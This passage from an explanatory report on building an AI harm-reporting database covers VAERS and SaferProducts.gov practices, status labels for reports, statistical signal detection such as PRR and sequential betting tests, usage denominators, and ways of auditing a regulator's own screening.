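The fifth safeguard needs a law to enforce it. An independent database could ask a company to make such a promise but could not punish the company for breaking it, so the database should be more reluctant to pass on a reporter's exact words.

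### VAERS: publishing without a verdict

Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) enter reports in its database without waiting for a company's reply. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA have run the system since 1990. Anyone may report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not they believe the vaccine caused it. Before entering a report, staff number it and code the symptoms in standard medical terms.

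Staff follow up afterwards, mainly on serious reports, such as deaths, life-threatening illnesses, hospital stays and permanent disabilities. They ask for medical records and, after a death, the death certificate and any autopsy report. Their main purpose is to find patterns across many reports, so they do not publish a verdict on each one.

James Laidler, an American doctor, tested the openness of the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the 2000s by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted his report. Someone from VAERS later telephoned him and deleted it with his permission. By his account, it would have stayed in the database if he had refused.

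The same openness has let regulators catch real dangers early. In April 2021 US authorities paused use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot, out of nearly seven million doses given.

Before searching VAERS data, users must acknowledge a notice that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, coincidental or unverifiable, and that the number of reports cannot show that a vaccine caused a problem. But people can quote the numbers without the warning. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told his viewers that, according to VAERS, 3,362 Americans had apparently died after Covid vaccinations, or about 30 a day. Health workers at that time had to report deaths after Covid vaccination whatever the cause, and among 100 million adults, tens of thousands die every month regardless of vaccination.

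Officials have made contested claims from such reports too. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that federal health officials planned to link Covid vaccines to the deaths of 25 children, apparently based on VAERS reports. That November, Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine division, told his staff in a memo that at least ten children had died because of the vaccines. He cited a review of 96 reported deaths rather than a raw count of reports, but the memo did not include the case details or the reviewers' reasoning, so outside experts could not check the conclusion. A database that publishes a judgement about cause should also publish who made it and the evidence they used.

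In 2023, the medical journal BMJ described another weakness of VAERS. The public file contained only the initial reports, while corrections and details from medical records went into a separate internal file. There are privacy reasons for withholding medical records, but this left the public with the least checked version of every case.

### Three designs for an AI database

An AI regulator could verify reports before entering them, enter them at once with a status label, or keep a confidential intake file alongside a public file of verified reports.

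| Design | Speed | Unfairness to companies | Suppressed warnings | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before entry | Weeks or months | Low | Many, because true reports without available proof never appear | High |
| Enter at once with a label | Days | High, because false reports appear beside true ones | Few | Low at first; staff choose what to check later |
| Confidential file and public file | Days for staff, months for the public | Low | Many for the public, fewer for staff | Highest, because staff maintain and secure two files |

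With the error rates assumed earlier, 340 of 1,000 reports pass the first screen. Publishing them all immediately would put 160 false allegations in the database. Waiting for an independent second check would cut that to 32, but it would also lose 18 more true reports and delay the other true ones. Waiting might do far more harm than good if even a few of the 18 concerned doses of heart medicine.

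Suppose a first screen costs $20 per report and a full check costs $1,000. Verifying before entry then costs $360,000, with $20,000 for screening and $340,000 for full checks. Entering reports at once costs $20,000 if staff check nothing further, but $360,000 if they eventually do all the full checks, so that design saves money only if some records stay unchecked. The two-file design costs at least $360,000, but it keeps the 18 rejected true reports in the confidential file, where staff can compare them with later reports.

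SaferProducts.gov is close to the second design. It publishes reports after a short delay and keeps incomplete ones in a private file. The Commission displays a general notice that it does not guarantee the accuracy of the contents, but the Code of Federal Regulations does not provide for a label on each record. A report that nobody has looked into therefore appears under the same notice as one that an investigator has fully confirmed.

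The best choice for AI harms is probably the SaferProducts.gov timetable with labels added. Every report would start in a confidential file, where staff could remove personal details and hear from the company. After about 20 business days, each report that had passed the screen would get a public entry, whether or not anyone had verified it. Without this deadline, warnings could stay in the confidential file indefinitely. Staff could hold back instructions for an attack that still works, or anything a court had sealed, but they would publish a one-line placeholder instead.

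Under this arrangement, the regulator would still publish some false allegations, and a short seller could try to profit from one. A regulator worried about this could leave out the company's name until it had confirmed the event, but the warning would then be much less useful to the product's users.

### Six status labels

A workable set might have six labels, though nobody has tested these on readers.

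| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unverified | The report passed the screen, but nobody has confirmed its claims |
| Event confirmed | Evidence that the reporter does not control shows that the event happened; the cause is still open |
| Cause supported | The event is confirmed, and two assessors working separately judged that the AI system probably contributed to the harm |
| Disputed | There is credible evidence on both sides, and staff cannot settle the matter |
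| Cannot be checked | The necessary evidence is missing or out of reach |
| Refuted | Evidence shows that a central claim is false |

A company must provide evidence to have a report labelled "disputed". If a denial were enough, a company could get the label attached to every report about it by sending a form letter.

The heart patient's report might move through the labels like this. The dates and findings are invented.

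| Date | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | He files his report, and it passes the screen two days later | None; not yet public |
| 11 March | Staff send the company a paraphrase without his name | None; not yet public |
| 20 March | The company replies that it cannot find the conversation | None; not yet public |
| 25 March | Staff publish the report and the reply together | Unverified |
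| 8 April | He agrees to share his account details; the company finds the conversation, and the hospital confirms his stay | Event confirmed |
| 20 May | His records show that he had felt worse all week; both assessors rate the link to the chatbot as only "possible" | Event confirmed |
| 22 June | Staff obtain a hospital blood test showing a toxic level of the drug, and his sister's phone shows a message he sent that evening: "The app says take two" | Cause supported |

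The last change needs both the message, which connects the chatbot's advice to the overdose, and the blood test, which connects the overdose to the hospital stay.

If the company's log had shown that the chatbot warned him not to double the dose, staff would have marked the report "refuted". If the company had deleted the conversation on its normal schedule before anyone asked for it, the right label would have been "cannot be checked".

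Each change to a report's label should carry a date and a sentence about the evidence, and the earlier labels should remain visible. A researcher could then see that the report was unverified in March, and a journalist who quoted it that month could see what to update. The label should also appear in every row of any downloadable file, because people who copy a table of totals rarely copy the notice on the home page.

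A record marked "event confirmed" should list any important facts that remain unknown, because one label will not always fit the whole record. Paeth and colleagues, for example, describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm to the families is well established, but it is unclear exactly when the authorities began using the algorithmic parts of the process.

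### Wording, correction and removal at the AIID

The AIID expresses much of its caution in the title of each record, which people are likely to copy along with the claim. Atherton and McGregor match the wording to what the sources establish.

| What the sources show | Wording of the title |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| The company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | The event as fact, with caution about disputed causes or harm |
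| A court or regulator has formally found a violation | The finding as fact, naming the body where useful |
| A settlement without an admission | Still "allegedly" |
| A dispute over whether AI made a picture or recording | A statement that attributes the judgement to its source |

Under these rules, the heart patient's record might first be titled "Chatbot Allegedly Advised Heart Patient to Double Dose". Once the company had admitted that the conversation took place, the title could state the advice as fact and become "Chatbot Advised Heart Patient to Double Dose, Allegedly Leading to Hospital Stay".

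A regulator should use both labels and careful wording. The labels distinguish a claim that nobody has examined from one that a court has examined for two years without reaching a decision, while "allegedly" covers both. Careful wording is still needed because a headline writer is more likely to drop a label than a word in the middle of a sentence.

Later evidence can undermine a record. The guide's examples are a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video was a deepfake. Editors should then stop adding material or revise the record to show the doubt, and they should not keep a confident statement merely because an earlier source made it. According to the guide, a deepfake detector's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI made something. If the evidence no longer supports any role for AI, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.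 Editors can add a note explaining a dispute about AI involvement, and they should correct errors openly instead of quietly changing which event a record describes.

If a regulator removes a refuted report completely, people who have already copied the claim will never find out that it was wrong. The regulator could instead delete the report's text and the company's name from the search results but keep the record number, the date and a line explaining the removal. The company would no longer appear beside a false accusation, and outsiders could still see how many reports the regulator had removed and why.

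Reporters may also ask for removal, sometimes under pressure. A company settling with an injured customer might pay only if the customer withdraws the report. The SaferProducts.gov rule makes this harder because it requires reporters who retract a report to state in writing that they supplied materially inaccurate information. A customer whose report was true would have to lie in writing to a federal agency to get the payment. An AI database could adopt the same rule, with an exception for reporters who face threats or whose published reports have revealed who they are. In those cases, staff could remove the identifying details and keep the rest of the record.

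## Using reports that cannot be verified one by one

Some reports will always stay marked "unverified" or "cannot be checked", because the company's log has expired or the reporter has stopped answering. Drug regulators hold large numbers of such reports and search them for patterns. An AI regulator can do the same, but some of the patterns it finds will come from how people report rather than from how a product behaves.

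### Comparing shares of reports

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how often one kind of harm appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all other products. An analyst first sorts the reports into four cells. The figures here are invented.

| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 30 | b = 270 | 300 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 4,900 | 5,000 |

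PRR = (a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d)) = (30/300) / (100/5,000) = 5

The share of reports that involve self-harm is therefore five times as high for X as for other chatbots. The method's main advantage is that the analyst can calculate this without knowing how many people use X.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the method on UK reports about 15 new drugs. They flagged a drug and reaction pair if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Of the 481 resulting flags, further evaluation found that 70 per cent were already known reactions, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17 per cent needed more work. The high share of known reactions suggests that the method finds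 real problems. But an AI regulator has no comparable list of known harms, so sorting its flags would take longer.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft, adds a 95 per cent confidence interval. The analyst calculates

s = √(1/a + 1/c − 1/(a + b) − 1/(c + d))

and then divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96s). For X, s is about 0.20 and the interval runs from 3.4 to 7.4. Under the draft, a pair deserves attention if it has at least three cases and the lower end of the interval is at least 1, so X easily qualifies.

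Suppose staff then find that 25 of the 30 self-harm reports are copies sent by one campaign and describe no separate harm. Without the copies, the ratio is (5/275) / (100/5,000), or 0.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.2. The original interval allowed for chance but not for copying, so even its lower end was far too high. This is why the European Medicines Agency wanted staff to check for duplicates and poor data before treating a high ratio as a potential safety signal.

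The ratio can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with self-harm on X. If X's maker fixes a billing fault that had caused 150 of the other complaints, the ratio doubles to 10. If a rival chatbot receives 400 new reports of self-harm, the ratio for X falls to about 1.1 and a real problem with X could go unnoticed, so a low ratio is poor evidence of safety.

A regulator that compares 200 chatbots on 30 kinds of harm makes 6,000 comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of Japanese reports about antibiotics, used the same three thresholds as Evans and colleagues but added a statistical correction for such chance results.

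If the ratio is still high after these checks, it justifies an inquiry. Staff could read the 30 reports closely, ask the company for logs and test the model. The ratio does not justify a finding that X causes self-harm, because X might be a companion app that attracts people who are already at risk. It also does not mean that 10 per cent of X's users harm themselves, or that X is five times as dangerous as other chatbots. All three claims would need evidence from outside the reports.

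### Testing reports as they arrive

A regulator that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests that limit this risk no matter how often staff check the results. The tests are meant to find groups of people whom a system harms more often than others.

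The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. Staff choose a factor, β, and the software raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users. Staff must therefore know what share of users each group makes up. The basic version also assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, although Dai and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed.

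One of their tests works like a bet. Suppose women over 65 make up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users, and the regulator wants an alarm if they send more than 20 per cent of the reports (β = 2). The software starts with an imaginary dollar. In a simple version, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20 per cent of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is

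0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,

so the bet makes no money on average. If the group sends 40 per cent of the reports, the dollar typically grows to $100 after about 65 reports, and the software raises the alarm.

A bet with no advantage has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning $1 into $100. If the regulator watches ten groups and raises an alarm when the $1 bet on any of them reaches $100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 per cent, even if the test runs for years. In the full version, the software adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

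Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on real US vaccine reports from VAERS that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a Covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had received a vaccine, because the official figures gave age and sex separately.

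The second trial used real US mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated the reports. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and varied who complained about a refusal. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings for the betting test with β = 1.2.

| Who complains | Reports before the first alarm | Flagged group's true risk, compared with the average |
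|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 times |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 times |

The betting test found groups at higher risk even when many complaints did not describe the harm in question. A quicker test was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, the quicker test raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the average risk of the groups it flagged was only 1.05 times the overall average. A stricter β makes detection much slower. At β = 1.8, with complaints mostly from people with healthy finances, the betting test usually needed more than 16,000 reports.

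### When some groups report more than others

The tests limit false alarms about a group's share of the reports. To learn anything about harm, staff also need to know how readily the group reports. Let b be the group's number of reports per real harm, divided by the same figure for the whole population. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its risk of harm is at least

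β/b

times the average. Dai and colleagues give an example with β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, where the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If b could be as high as 2, the formula guarantees only 0.875, so the group might be safer than average and simply complain more.

A second formula gives the share of the group that the system has harmed. Let t be the rate at which harmed members report and f the rate at which unharmed members report, both as multiples of the whole population's reporting rate. If t is greater than f, the harmed share is at least

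(β − f)/(t − f).

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. If f is 1.5, the formula guarantees nothing, because false reports alone could explain the group's large share. Staff cannot work out t or f from the reports alone, so they would need a survey of users or a sample of fully investigated reports.

A campaign could easily trigger a false alarm in the betting test. In the simple version, fourteen copied reports in a row from women over 65 would turn $1 into $111 and set off the alarm, so staff have to group duplicates before running the test. The test can also miss real harm when a group underreports. If a chatbot harms a group twice as often as other users, but its members are half as likely to report each harm, the group sends only its normal share of reports and the alarm doesn't go off.

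The method suits a regulator that receives many personal reports about one system. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude catalogues of separate accidents from its scope, and the AIID fits that description. Even a regulator would need the company to disclose its users' ages, sexes or other relevant characteristics.

### The missing denominator

If reports of harm double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may have used it. To tell these apart, regulators need a denominator, which is the number of uses or users from which the reported harms come. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that regulators have one for self-driving cars because they can count crashes per million miles. For deepfakes or automated hiring, nobody publishes a comparable measure of use.

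People may also disagree about which denominator to use. For AI in hospitals, Santoro suggests three: every output the system produces, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient visit in which it is active. Suppose a hospital records ten harms in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 20,000 visits. The rate is then one in 100,000 outputs, one in 5,000 decisions or one in 2,000 visits, so a company would have an obvious reason to prefer counting outputs.

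In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues show how much the denominator can matter. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support, then compared the number of matching database records with estimates based mainly on figures from OpenAI.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
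|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60 per cent | 33 per cent | 0.56 times |

On these estimates, each conversation became safer, although more people were harmed overall. The total harm grew much more slowly than the databases alone would suggest, and someone who looked only at them would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

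The estimates are rough because they assume that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users and get similar answers, and because they rely on OpenAI's measurements of its own products. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the others. With those margins, their model gave a 59 per cent chance that use was rising while harm per conversation was not, a 10 per cent chance that harm per conversation was rising, and a 32 per cent chance that it was impossible to tell which.

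Companies would have to supply better denominators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that accurate monitoring depends on better reporting of exposure, meaning how much people use a system, and on more detailed dates for incidents. For example, a regulator could ask each large chatbot company for its monthly number of conversations about medicines, without asking to read any of them.

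### How harms drop out before they reach a database

Even with a good denominator, the regulator would know only about the harms that someone reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Detection: somebody can notice the harm.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. Recording: a record of the harm exists and survives.
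4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The heart patient could have dropped out at any of them. He might have blamed his illness for the hospital stay, deleted the chat, or told only his sister.

Losses at successive stages compound. If half of the harms pass each of six stages, one in 64 reaches the database. If 60 per cent pass each stage, about one in 21 does, so the number of entries roughly triples even though the amount of harm has not changed.

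Some harms are also less likely than others to reach a database. A shocking answer from an American chatbot will probably get there if it spreads on social media. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear, because each victim sees only a refused loan. The AIID's editors, Atherton and McGregor, therefore warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety rates unless they have a defensible denominator and explain what the database is likely to miss. They add that merging two names for one company can change its count without any new incident.

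Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same from one year to the next cancels out when the years are compared. If a database always misses 95 per cent of harms, twice as many entries still means twice as much harm. The bias does not cancel out if it changes between the years, for example because a television report leads more victims to come forward in the second year.

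### After the news coverage

People's reporting can change quickly. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine used in New Zealand, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the same active ingredient. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to the drug in about 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, it received more than 1,400. Researchers at the University of Auckland compared the months before and after television coverage of the tablets and found that adverse reaction reports increased after the broadcasts, particularly reports of symptoms the programmes had mentioned.

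Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablet, and people may first learn from news coverage that it could be causing their symptoms and that they can report them. So the extra reports are still worth reading, but they are a poor measure of how much the risk has changed.

An analyst can first separate the date of each event from the date of its report. Suppose a regulator usually receives five reports a week about a chatbot and self-harm, and receives 40 in the week after a documentary. If 34 of them describe events from earlier months, only six concern the latest week, so there is little sign of a new surge in harm. The 34 older cases suggest that the regulator had been missing many events. It would have to wait a few weeks before concluding this, because some people take time to report.

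Comparing reports of different harms can also help show whether publicity caused a rise. If a documentary mentions only self-harm, but reports of bad medical advice from the same chatbot rise just as much, viewers may have just learned how to complain. If only self-harm reports rise, their proportional reporting ratio (PRR) will rise too, and the analyst should recalculate it using only reports filed before the broadcast. Records made before the broadcast, such as a hospital letter or a saved chat, are especially useful because the coverage cannot have influenced them.

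In databases built from news stories, continuing coverage of an event can also create new entries. The OECD's monitor groups related articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event may become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about trends from the monitor's 77 matching records for 2025, which left three individual cases.

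### Measuring the regulator's own checks

The random check of rejected reports suggested earlier shows only which reports a regulator wrongly rejected, so the regulator should sample accepted reports too. Suppose a regulator accepts 2,000 reports in a year and rejects 8,000. It picks 100 of each at random and investigates them fully, including any that looked hopeless the first time. The investigators find that 16 of the accepted reports are false and five of the rejected ones are true. Applying those shares to the whole year gives an estimated 320 false reports among those accepted and 400 true reports among those rejected.

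| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,680 | 320 | 2,000 |
| Rejected | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |

The regulator should publish two error rates from this table. It rejected 400 of 2,080 true reports, or 19 per cent, and accepted 320 of 7,920 false ones, or 4 per cent. If it published only the finding that 5 per cent of rejected reports were true, readers might not realise that it had rejected almost a fifth of the true reports.

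A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If five of the 100 rejected reports are true, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that are true runs from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent (using Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages). The regulator may have rejected anywhere from about 170 to 890 true reports. If it investigated 400 and found 20 true ones, the interval would narrow to between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent, or about 260 to 610 reports. At the $1,000 per full check assumed earlier, the larger sample would cost $400,000 instead of $100,000.

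To choose a sample size in advance, staff can use

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/E²,

where p is the error rate they expect and E is the margin they will accept. For an expected rate of 5 per cent and a margin of two percentage points, they need about 456 reports. A small agency could spread these over several years, or sample more heavily from rejected reports that alleged serious injury and adjust for this in its calculations.

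Investigators will not be able to settle some of the sampled reports. If they find five true reports among 100 rejected ones but cannot decide about another 15, the share of true reports in the sample could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent. The regulator should also publish the number of undecided reports, because leaving them out would hide the cases in which its methods work worst.

Blind double grading tests whether a decision depends on who makes it. Two reviewers assess the same reports without seeing each other's answers or the original decision. Suppose they both accept 40 of 200 reports, both reject 130, and disagree about 30, with each accepting 15 that the other rejects. They agree on 85 per cent, but two people who accepted reports at random at the same rates would agree on about 60 per cent. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is

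(0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62.

Staff should then discuss the 30 disagreements, since several may come from one badly worded instruction.

Planted reports can test whether reviewers are right, and not only whether they agree, because the testers know the correct answers. In 2014, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office applied for subsidised health insurance online and by telephone under 12 invented identities, and obtained coverage for 11 of them. An AI regulator could similarly submit 50 invented reports with forged screenshots, along with disguised versions of old reports that it had fully confirmed. If staff accept six of the 50 forgeries, the estimated rate of wrongly accepting forgeries is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 24 per cent.

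Only a few people should know which reports are planted, and they must withdraw each one before staff contact a company or publish anything. The regulator should plant only a small number so that the test does not delay real reports. The result applies only to the kinds of forgery the testers thought of, so they should update their examples as forgers' methods change.

Existing audits of AI databases have narrower aims. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to look for duplicate names, weak dates, overconfident titles and outdated terms. Fixing these makes the records easier to find and count, but it does not show how many true reports the editors turned away. Mengesha and colleagues compared how a language model and a human panel sorted incident records on two questions. The model's answers fell within the range of disagreement among the humans, but the researchers call the test a sanity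 check because it had so few data points. The test measured whether the model could recognise a relevant record, not whether the event had happened.
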